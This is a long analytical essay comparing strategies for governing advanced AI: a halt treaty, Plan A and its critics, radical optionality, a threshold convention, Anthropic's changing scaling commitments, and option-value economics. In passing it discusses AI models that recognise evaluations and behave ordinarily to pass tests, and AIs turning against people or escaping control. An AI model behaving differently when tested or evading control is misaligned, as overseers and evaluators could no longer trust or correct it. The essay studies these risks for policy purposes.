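Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an agreement closer to Plan S. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also depends on the United States and China, chip tracking and inspections. It reaches a full halt in stages. Once the limits are fully in force, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of most estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations are allowed under monitoring. Countries also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, but people can keep using existing AI.

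The treaty therefore bans much of the research that Plan A would publish. It also sets no date for superintelligence, and the halt lasts until countries can go ahead safely. Reaching the halt in stages is sensible because governments can find out whether inspections work before they depend on them completely.

Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that no agreement lasts forever, and AI progress would resume at full speed once this one collapsed. He also thinks a world with no legitimate progress would be more exposed to a secret project, and that people would lose the wealth and safety research that human-level AIs could provide. He says he might prefer Plan S if countries could make agreements that stayed stable for decades.

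While a halt lasts, it has a clear advantage in avoiding permanent damage, since regulators cannot wrongly approve a system that nobody may build. But people learn less about more capable AI, because there is none to study. The treaty also shows a weakness of keeping a plan ready for a crisis. Its drafters thought its limits would be sufficient if countries adopted them at the time, but warned that advances in AI could make them less effective. Such a plan needs regular revision even before it is used.

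### Does a plan leave room for trial and error?

Séb Krier, who works for an AI lab and used to work for the British government, opposes drawing up a large plan in advance. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism at length. Krier says that government strategies usually keep many options open, whereas a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy resembles central planning at its worst. He doesn't object to preparing, but thinks this kind of preparation "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He says societies have always muddled through, and he would make an exception only for a narrow set of risks such as engineered diseases. He also fears the powers the plan would give states.

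Krier adds that people learn about a technology by developing it. Researchers know much more about AI models than they did a few years ago. He thinks the world would now be in a far worse place if developers had paused at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

The authors reply that Plan A gives people much more room for experiment. Without it, they expect developers to have a few months at most to try out safety methods before having to trust AIs more capable than themselves. With it, developers and regulators would have about ten more years, and companies would have to publish their evidence, so outsiders could learn from it too. The authors agree that pausing at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, which is why they would pause only near the highest level of capability that people can still control. They also deny wanting a central planner. They defend detailed plans by comparison with the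 Normandy landings of 1944, which nobody expected to go exactly as written but which would have been hopeless to attempt without a plan.

If a feedback cycle takes 18 months, a decade has room for six full rounds of correction and three months has room for none. Trial and error takes time, as the paper argues, and Krier's preferred method needs that time as much as the paper's does. If AI progress is very fast, an unplanned transition would contain few trials and perhaps only one large error.

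But the ten years allow trials only within the plan. Developers could test many safety methods, and the United States and China could compare their regulations, but the deal itself, with its control of chips, compulsory publication and shared ceiling, could be tried only once. One reader commenting on the reply notes that compulsory publication is a very big change to make at the start, so someone could fairly say the plan fixes too much in advance. An author says elsewhere in the comments that the plan could work with weaker transparency rules. That makes it more flexible than Krier allows, but it leaves open which parts are essential. The tabletop exercises that went wrong without such transparency suggest that it may matter a good deal.

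Krier's deepest disagreement with Plan A is about speed. He doubts that superintelligence would come as a sudden, uncontrollable leap, and he expects AI to spread through the economy much more slowly than Plan A assumes. If he is right, societies will have their six rounds anyway, and Plan A would impose enormous controls to gain time they already had. If Plan A is right, waiting for evidence of a sudden speed-up could use up the time needed to respond to it. Neither side's arguments about planning settle this. But a slowdown and a detailed plan are separate, so a government might accept Plan A's case for more time and still follow Krier's advice about how to use it.

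### What a broken deal leaves behind

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks it could make a race more dangerous. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study it, where the wood stands for computing power. Under Plan A, governments hold back new AI methods from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres, and computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

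The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI, about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, the speed-up is

5^(log₁₀ C).

That is 25 times in 2033. In 2040, when C is 10,000, it is 625 times, which Davidson rounds to 600. Something that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use a stock of published methods that the regulators had banned.

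These figures are probably too high for the later years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take time however many computers are available. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it on the first day. Even so, an explosion that lasted a month instead of a year would leave governments very little time to correct anything.

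Plan A's safeguard is that each country could destroy the data centres the other builds after the deal. The new American ones would be somewhere like Mongolia and the new Chinese ones somewhere like Canada, so that neither country would have to attack the other's home territory. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the explosion could be over, and a country planning to cheat could prepare to defend its data centres. Above all, he doubts that governments would choose to use the safeguard. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to hit back, but here that expectation would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories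 and robots, or the cheating country could soon rebuild. By the 2030s this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and says it should be, so that no government uses the threat in a dispute over tariffs. He expects governments to destroy the data centres only to prevent something they feared more. He also concedes that they might back down. For example, a new American president might announce that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other countries might think this was probably true and not dare to act. He still considers this better than the present race, because people would have had several more years to understand AI and examine such claims.

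How much the danger matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one would do little additional harm. If there would otherwise be no explosion and the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, Plan A could make matters much worse. Kokotajlo thinks that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, so he has reason to worry less about the stockpile than someone more optimistic.

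Davidson's alternative is to stop building computing power at first and let AI methods improve slowly. He argues that this has option value, meaning it keeps a choice open until more is known. If it turned out badly, countries could start building data centres, whereas changing course under Plan A would mean destroying data centres that people had come to depend on. Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. More computing power would also let developers use safety methods that were, say, ten times less efficient.

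Each route leaves something behind. Governments can in principle destroy a data centre, but they can't make people forget an idea. Destroying data centres would do more harm each year that Plan A succeeds, and by 2037 most Americans would be living on income that the data centres helped to produce. The plan is fairly reversible when the deal is new. By the late 2030s governments could still shut the data centres down, but doing so would be so harmful that the deal might be close to lock-in.

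### Recommendation or forecast?

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, objects that *AI 2040* is written as an optimistic forecast, so readers can't easily tell what the authors want from what they merely expect. For example, people hand much of their control over the world to AIs in 2040, and it is unclear whether the authors think this is the best possible outcome or only the best one that governments would accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, since the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as the progress of safety research and the wishes of voters.

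Kokotajlo agrees that the scenario could have been clearer. He says the authors recommend only the key measures, and that readers should treat most of the rest as a prediction of what would follow from them. This still leaves some cases unclear. For example, foreigners in the scenario receive a smaller dividend than Americans, which the authors expect but do not want.

The paper defends writing a full plan because it requires specificity. It reports that, during the writing, an appealing idea often turned out to conflict with another part of the plan, which a list of separate recommendations might never have shown. This is an advantage in a field where reforms depend on each other. Krier worries that so much detail can create a false sense of coherence, which is also a fair point. If a plan needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened,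 the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent, however well they fit together.

Mixing forecast and advice also makes mistakes harder to notice. If the economy were growing by 10 per cent a year in 2033 instead of the predicted 85, someone would have to decide whether the error was harmless or a reason to change the plan.

Ngo also thinks the scenario overstates rivalry with China and neglects politics at home, where many people already want to restrain AI whatever other countries do. This criticism changed Kokotajlo's mind. Within three weeks of publication he told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because this would bring benefits at once and make the American offer more credible. He suggests first requiring companies to use at least 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers. That would leave at most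 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now use about half. One government could pass that rule alone, see whether it worked, and repeal it if it did not.

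## The case for building capacity now and deciding later

No government could enforce the computing rule that Kokotajlo suggests without knowing what companies use their computers for. Supporters of the third strategy, building capacity now and deciding later, would start by filling such gaps in what governments know. Their approach keeps more choices open than a comprehensive plan does, but it works only if somebody recognises when it is time to decide.

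### Mixed scanning

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed an early form of the idea in 1967. Like Lindblom, he thought officials could not analyse everything. But according to the textbook chapter *Policy Adoption*, he argued that deciding by small steps tends to favour the most powerful and best organised interests and offers no guidance on fundamental decisions, such as whether to go to war. Such decisions are rare, but they set the framework for many smaller ones.

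In Etzioni's alternative, "mixed scanning", officials survey the whole field roughly, choose a basic direction, and then work out the details in small steps. His example is a worldwide system of weather satellites. Photographing the entire sky in detail would produce more data than analysts could handle, while watching only the places where storms had formed recently would miss a storm somewhere new. He would use a wide-angle camera to cover the whole sky in little detail and a second camera to look closely at anything suspicious.

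Suppose analysts have 100 hours to study 1,000 areas of the sky. If a rough look takes three minutes and a close look takes an hour, they can survey every area roughly in 50 hours and spend the other 50 on the 50 most suspicious areas. As Etzioni admitted, they will still miss any trouble in the remaining areas that only the detailed camera could have shown. An AI regulator could likewise collect brief reports on every leading model and test only a few thoroughly, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might look ordinary in the rough survey and not be chosen for thorough testing.

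Etzioni returned to the subject in 2012 in *The Limits of Knowledge*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He advised people who know little to make as few irrevocable commitments as possible at the start, to spread their decisions over time, and to keep larger reserves the less they know. Someone building a house, for example, should keep the right to change the architect's plans after seeing what the digging turns up. Builders usually charge for that right, and economists have ways of calculating when it is worth the price.

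### Radical optionality

The fullest version of this strategy for AI comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the ability to regulate well later, and they rest their case on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
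2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The case depends mainly on combining the second and fourth assumptions. Uncertainty about the risks is a reason to delay strict rules but not everything else, since institutions take a long time to build.

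Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market. They say people who favour this usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Even a firm believer in free markets would not let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and AI may have military uses of similar importance. If governments will eventually have to step in, companies also have an interest in competent intervention, because an unprepared government is likely to act late and too harshly.

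They also reject strict rules made early, because governments have been bad at predicting technology. The United States passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Such rules are also hard to remove. They think a rule that allowed only AI already proven safe would block every revolutionary technology, including AI that might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

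Instead of such a rule, they prefer the rough presumption that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This is weak evidence about AI, because the strongest argument for early rules is the risk of human extinction, and no one would have survived to record a technology that caused it.

Their proposed measures would mostly give governments information and people who can use it.

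| Measure | What a government gains | What it may cost companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Private details of test results and security | Staff time, and leaks if the agency is careless |
| Transparency duties | Published safety plans that outsiders can examine | Some loss of trade secrets |
| Audits | A check on whether companies follow their own plans | More staff time, and access for outsiders |
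| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from employees, even when nobody has broken a law | Some baseless lawsuits, and a risk that staff take secrets with them |
| Evaluation bodies | Its own tests of new models, and practice in running them | Time spent working with testers |
| Expert hiring | Staff ready for an emergency | Competition for scarce researchers |
| Security standards | Less chance that a foreign state steals a model | Spending on security |

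Whistleblower protection fills a gap left by reporting duties. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. A company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, so an employee who raised concerns would not have been reporting a crime. Winter and Bullock support a bill in the US Congress that would protect such an employee.

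They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold without waiting for the legislature to pass a new bill.

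Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws for a similar reason. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban from a larger bill. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have repealed a mistaken ban and might never have passed federal laws to replace the state ones.

### Do these measures cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation, and good evidence supports this for reporting requirements. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report regularly to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump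 revoked the executive order behind it.

The claim is weaker for the other measures on the list. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are a heavier burden, that publication can expose trade secrets, and that badly designed reporting rules could become onerous. The measures are also a light burden partly because they restrict companies so little. A company can report a dangerous capability and release the model the next day. The more serious consequences come when a government uses its new powers or fails to use them in time.

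The cost to taxpayers does not worry Winter and Bullock, who would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of helping with such an important transition would justify it many times over. If B is the benefit and C the cost, the expected gain is

0.05B − C,

and B is so large that C hardly matters. But a measure can also do harm, for example if a government abuses it, and with stakes this high the harm could be as large as the benefit. With a probability q of a harm H, the expected gain is

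0.05B − qH − C.

If H equals B and q is also 5 per cent, the measure is not worth having even if it is free. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, so their argument supports spending freely on testers and engineers much more strongly than it supports giving governments new powers.

This may be why they leave out wider emergency powers, although a sudden disaster would call for them. They point to a dispute in which, as they see it, the American Department of War used powers meant for foreign enemies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Forcing a company to change a model could be essential in an emergency but an abuse at any other time. As a partial safeguard, they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

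Reports and audits help a government notice a fault sooner, and experts help it decide on a remedy sooner. But because the list leaves out emergency powers, little on it shortens the time needed to put the remedy into effect. Flexible definitions help only where a law already exists for an agency to update. Suppose noticing, deciding and implementing take 12, 6 and 18 months. Halving the first two cuts the whole feedback cycle from 36 months to 27, which is still slow.

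Some libertarians worry that a regulator with new powers will use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They give a similar answer to people who fear that flexible agencies would weaken democracy, and add that an unprepared government might resort to something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in secret. Others would leave oversight to private bodies. Winter and Bullock reply that even the leading proposals for this need a competent public office to license the private regulators, and only a government can force an unwilling company to comply.

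Supervision by politicians can make a regulator worse as well as better. In a comment on a shorter version of Bullock's (2026) argument, one reader notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry. The reader doubts that such a body can keep expert staff and test ideas freely. A government that builds capacity now cannot be sure who will control it when it is needed.

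### A convention at the threshold

Winter and Bullock do not say exactly when governments should act. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, offers a procedure, though he describes it as work in progress that he does not plan to take further. He expects that AI may soon compress decades of technological change into months or years, and he proposes a "convention" at the start of this period to agree on how to govern it.

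Countries would first agree on a threshold that marks the beginning. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. The threshold should come before any country has far more power than the rest and before AI threatens catastrophe, but late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI can help with the negotiations.

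The United States would commit beforehand to pause the development of frontier AI for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed. Other countries could send delegates if they paused too and let others verify it. During the month the delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, income for people without work, and any rights that AI systems should have. MacAskill proposes negotiating these together because they affect one another, which is the usual argument for comprehensive reform, but he would wait to settle them until people know more.

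One objection is that a country in the lead has little reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack. Leaders may also fear that very fast change would weaken their own position. MacAskill's proposal would require much less of a president than Plan A, since the pause is short and the United States would probably have the final say on the treaties. That makes the convention easier for Washington to accept but less attractive to other countries. They might also doubt that the United States would keep its promises once it was far ahead. He suggests building in guarantees, such as an agreement to continue AI development through an international project, but that would be a lot to settle in a month.

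If AI went from the threshold to overwhelming power within days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late. MacAskill thinks this is very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. He adds that countries could agree in advance that the pause would begin as soon as the panel made its declaration. They would also have to prepare the checks in advance, since monitoring equipment like Plan A's would take months to install.

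The plan also assumes that the leading country is more than a month ahead. MacAskill expects this but accepts that with a shorter lead the country might give up too much by pausing. A joint pause would ease the problem, since rivals would also stop and could not catch up. But they could use the month to try to steal the leader's models, and his only answer is that joining the convention should be worth more to them than stealing the models.

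The panel could also be wrong. One commenter on the proposal imagines it declaring an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark when nothing dramatic was happening, or governments waiting for an explosion that never came while smaller dangers piled up. MacAskill thinks an unnecessary convention would do little harm. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a missed explosion costs L, and the panel thinks the probability of an explosion is p. It should declare when pL > (1 − p)c, which is when

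p > c / (c + L).

If missing the explosion would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should declare whenever it puts the probability of an explosion above 5 per cent. But a panel that always declared at 5 per cent would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Governments would soon stop sending their best negotiators, and companies would resist the next pause. Countries would therefore need to be able to repeat the convention without much disruption, perhaps by starting with a few days of checks before a full month's pause.

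The risk that the threshold is never reached is easier to address. MacAskill does not want the convention to replace earlier measures, and he expects that agreeing to hold it at a threshold, rather than on a fixed date, would encourage governments to prepare. Drafters often do most of the work on a constitution before the constitutional convention meets. He considers ordinary regulation now the strongest alternative to his plan, but argues that negotiators at the threshold would have better information, help from AI and more support from people who had by then noticed the problem.

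### What happened to the labs' conditional commitments

Another way to decide later is to settle the response now and leave only its timing open, so nobody has to predict when it will be needed. Under a conditional commitment, a developer must do Y if its model can do X. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to add strong protection against misuse and theft before releasing it.

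Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that models of a given capability would need. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

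Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly worked. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish similar frameworks.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic found that its models had come close to some of them but could not tell whether they had crossed. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had written the rule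 specifically to cope with uncertainty, but the evidence came too slowly for it to work.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause, and moved the more demanding requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. An executive argued that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also began publishing a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

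Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, identify a flaw in the old design. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to declare. The promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they regret the loss of a signal that might have spurred governments to act, and they note that the company still largely assesses its own work. The blogger thezvi is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

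The replacement has some achievements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of its target. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January 2027. But the policy had reached version 3.4 by July, five months after version 3.0. A learning institution should revise its policies often, though frequent revision also makes its promises harder for outsiders to rely on.

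Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to do so. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress on safety, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also suspended the general release of new frontier models. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors at least did not treat a short pause as ruinous. A company can evidently slow down without a rule requiring it to, but it then also decides for itself when it has done enough.

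### Who decides that the time has come

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that the time for merely keeping options open had passed. Until then, he explained, Anthropic and many other advocates of AI safety had supported transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on jobs. He never thought these were enough, but the dangers were not yet visible, and few politicians would have accepted more. He also feared that laws written too early would miss the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own rules, where a fixed list of requirements could direct 95 per cent of the effort to things that turned out to matter little while omitting some of the biggest dangers. A company can correct such a list much more easily than a legislature can.

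Mythos Preview changed his mind. He argued that its ability to find security flaws showed AI had become a matter of national strategy, and he expected biological risks and risks from AI acting on its own to follow. He proposed rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

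Winter and Bullock had also cited Mythos Preview in April as a reason to protect whistleblowers. Two months later, Amodei cited it as a reason for binding rules. Even if they agree that a government should regulate once a risk is clear, they can disagree about whether it is clear. Amodei still favours waiting where he thinks the evidence is thin. On jobs, he would begin with better statistics and incentives for employers to keep their staff, and would add permanent income support only if the losses proved large and lasting. He wants the power to block releases to cover only the four dangers.

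A defender of waiting could answer Amodei by showing that voluntary restraint and existing law were coping with the new cyber risks, or that testers could not yet do what he asks. The second answer is serious because Anthropic itself said in February that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. A government tester in June would face the same ambiguity, and a company's lawyers would dispute every result. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since mandatory tests would probably burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

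But ambiguous test results are not a reason for a government to wait, either. It has to choose what happens when the testers are unsure. In 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards without proof that its models needed them. A law could do the same by requiring stronger protection unless testers could show that a model was below the threshold. The decision would then no longer rest with the company, which has the most to lose from declaring that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody else would have to declare it. Such a law would also cost more than Winter and Bullock's measures, because companies would sometimes pay for safeguards they did not need. Anthropic accepted that cost when it was moderate, but gave up its promise when keeping it might have meant pausing while competitors carried on. A national law would bind competitors in the same country, but not those abroad.

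## When it pays to wait and learn

Amodei and the supporters of radical optionality disagree about when governments should stop waiting. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1970s. They argue that the value of waiting depends on what a government can expect to learn in the meantime and what it could still undo afterwards.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a wilderness before it knows how much people will value the wilderness. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

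Suppose a dam would be worth 40 but would destroy a valley. If the valley survives, it will be worth either 60 or nothing, with equal odds. Its expected value is 30, so an ordinary comparison favours the dam. But suppose a survey will reveal the valley's value within a year. A government that waits for the survey will keep the valley if it is worth 60 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, which gives an average of 50. Waiting is worth 10 more than building now, minus any loss from the delay. Arrow and Fisher called this extra amount quasi-option value, and many writers call it option value.

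The result does not depend on risk aversion, because it compares only averages. It does require uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn, as the OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If the government could restore the valley for nothing, it could build the dam at once and remove it after a bad survey. If no survey were coming, the government would gain nothing by waiting. People who recommend waiting on AI often assume that waiting will give them a chance to learn, but Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk settled little.

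### Reforms that reveal information

A government can usually also carry out part of a reform and see what happens. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this choice with Eastern Europe in mind. In their model, a government can make two reforms together or try one first, and nobody knows how the whole economy will respond. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, writes that the outcome could have been anything from West Germany's post-war boom to the Weimar Republic.

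The two reforms are complementary, so the first one alone leaves the country worse off than before. But its results hint at how well both would work together. The government can then either complete the package or undo the first reform, which costs less than undoing both. Grigoriadis, in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides, splits the difference between the two strategies into three parts. In simplified notation,

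gradual − all at once = (1 − δ)S − (1 − δ)B + δV.

S is the expected payoff while only the first reform is in force, and it is negative because the first reform works badly without the second. B is the expected value of making both reforms at once, so the second term is the loss from delaying that value. V is the option value of turning back early, which is the loss the government can expect to avoid by abandoning the package after bad news. The weight δ is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the future matters more relative to the trial period.

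With δ at 0.9, S at −20, B at 30 and V at 15, the gradual strategy wins by 8.5. It would lose by 4.5 if the half-finished reform did enough damage to lower S to −150. It also loses if the first step teaches nothing, because V is then zero.

Dewatripont and Roland's model addresses part of the objection that small steps miss reforms that work only together. The reformer who tried accident reports without inspectors gave up when the score fell. The government in the model expects the first step to do some harm, and looks for signs of how the two reforms would perform together, such as whether the reports contain anything an inspector could use.

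The case for gradual reform also depends on what people are uncertain about. Suppose they know that a reform will benefit 60 per cent of the population but not which 60 per cent. A first step then reveals nothing new about how many people will benefit, and Grigoriadis's slides show that acting all at once does at least as well as acting gradually. With AI, the number who will benefit is uncertain too.

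Roland describes a school of economists who advised post-communist governments to move fast, so that their reforms would be irreversible before opponents could stop them. He objects that this could trap a country in institutions that work badly. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, found in simulations based on 25 post-communist countries that even a fairly small chance of reversal favoured gradual reform. But gradual reform can also become hard to reverse. In an earlier version of their paper, Dewatripont and Roland argued that it could encourage more investment, which would make the reforms harder to undo.

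### A trial with a deadline

Imagine a government that is thinking of replacing its taxes on wages with a tax on AI companies, in case automation leaves few wages to tax. The complete reform would pay 100 if it worked and lose 120 if it failed, and the odds are equal. Its expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10.

The government could instead try the new tax in one region. If the trial succeeded, the government would extend the tax to the whole country, and the delay would have cost 15. If it failed, going back would cost 10. The expected value is now

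0.5 × 85 − 0.5 × 10 = 37.5.

| Choice | If the reform is good | If the reform is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete reform, impossible to undo | 100 | −120 | −10 |
| Trial first | 85 | −10 | 37.5 |
| Complete reform, undone for 40 if bad | 100 | −40 | 30 |

Making the irreversible reform without a trial would make sense only if the government were at least 88 per cent sure that the new tax would work.

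This assumes that nothing goes wrong while the trial is running. Let q be the chance that mass unemployment arrives during the trial. Revenue from wages would collapse before the new system was ready, and the country would lose 120. The trial is then worth

(1 − q) × 37.5 − 120q = 37.5 − 157.5q.

This is better than −10, the value of the complete reform, only while q is below about 30 per cent. That limit also sets a maximum length for the trial, which is about 17 months if the crisis has a 2 per cent chance of beginning each month.

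Suppose the government keeps its old tax offices and records, so that it could return to taxing wages at a cost of 40. The complete reform is then worth 30, as the last row shows. The trial is worth more only while q is below about 5 per cent, so at 2 per cent a month it could last two months. If going back cost less than 25, the complete reform would be the better choice even with no risk of a crisis.

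The new tax covers the whole country in both versions of the complete reform, but the reform's expected value is 40 higher in the version the government can undo. A government that is short of time may therefore gain more by making a large reform reversible than by making it smaller. The 40 has to account for the losses of everyone who has come to rely on the new system, or the reform will look more reversible than it is.

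The example also assumes that the trial gives the right answer. If a bad reform passes the trial, the government goes on to lose 120. If bad reforms pass with probability f, the trial (with no crisis) is worth only 37.5 − 55f, so a trial that misses half of them is worth 10. Bad reforms passing is a particular problem with AI models that recognise when they are being tested. A trial can also make a good reform look bad. For example, AI companies could avoid a regional tax by moving to the next region, but could not avoid a national tax as easily.

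### When doing nothing is irreversible

The table's value of 0 for "no reform" is correct only if no crisis can come. If a crisis with a loss of 120 has probability q, "no reform" is worth −120q. Once q is above about 8 per cent, even the irreversible reform, which has an expected loss of 10, is better than doing nothing.

Economists met the same problem in climate policy. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two conflicting irreversible commitments. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that expects to learn more about the damage may want to emit less today. But money spent on pollution control cannot be recovered either, so the government may want to spend less until it knows how much is necessary. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) weighs the same two risks and gives an option value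 to precaution itself. "Wait and see" can therefore mean delaying emissions or delaying spending on pollution control, which are opposite policies.

AI policy has a similar conflict. If a government waits to regulate, developers may release open-weight models that nobody can recall, and firms may become too important for politicians to confront. If it regulates early, it may drive away companies or create rules that remain long after they are useful, like the American law on home taping. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) describes a common argument that we should hold off on an irreversible action because we can always take it later. Its weakest premise is that we can always act later, which may be true of a licensing law but not of a treaty that rivals would sign only this year.

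Irreversibility matters only if people might regret the choice. Setting up an evaluation office that turns out to be unnecessary wastes unrecoverable salaries, but that loss is small compared with the harm that could follow from releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Comparing such choices requires estimating how bad each mistake would be, and people disagree about that more than about option value.

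Unlike cuts in emissions, a pause in AI research may leave a government worse off when it ends. A government that cuts emissions for ten years and finds that it was too cautious can emit again, with less carbon in the air than there would otherwise have been, but one that ends a pause in AI research may face the faster race that Davidson warned of.

### Many small steps

The case for trials assumes that each small step is easy to take back. Suppose each step has a 98 per cent chance of staying reversible and the steps are independent. After twenty steps, the chance that all of them are still reversible is

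0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

After 35 steps, the chance that all of them have been safe is slightly less than half. To keep a 95 per cent chance over twenty steps, each would need to be about 99.7 per cent safe, a far higher standard than anyone would apply to a single minor reform.

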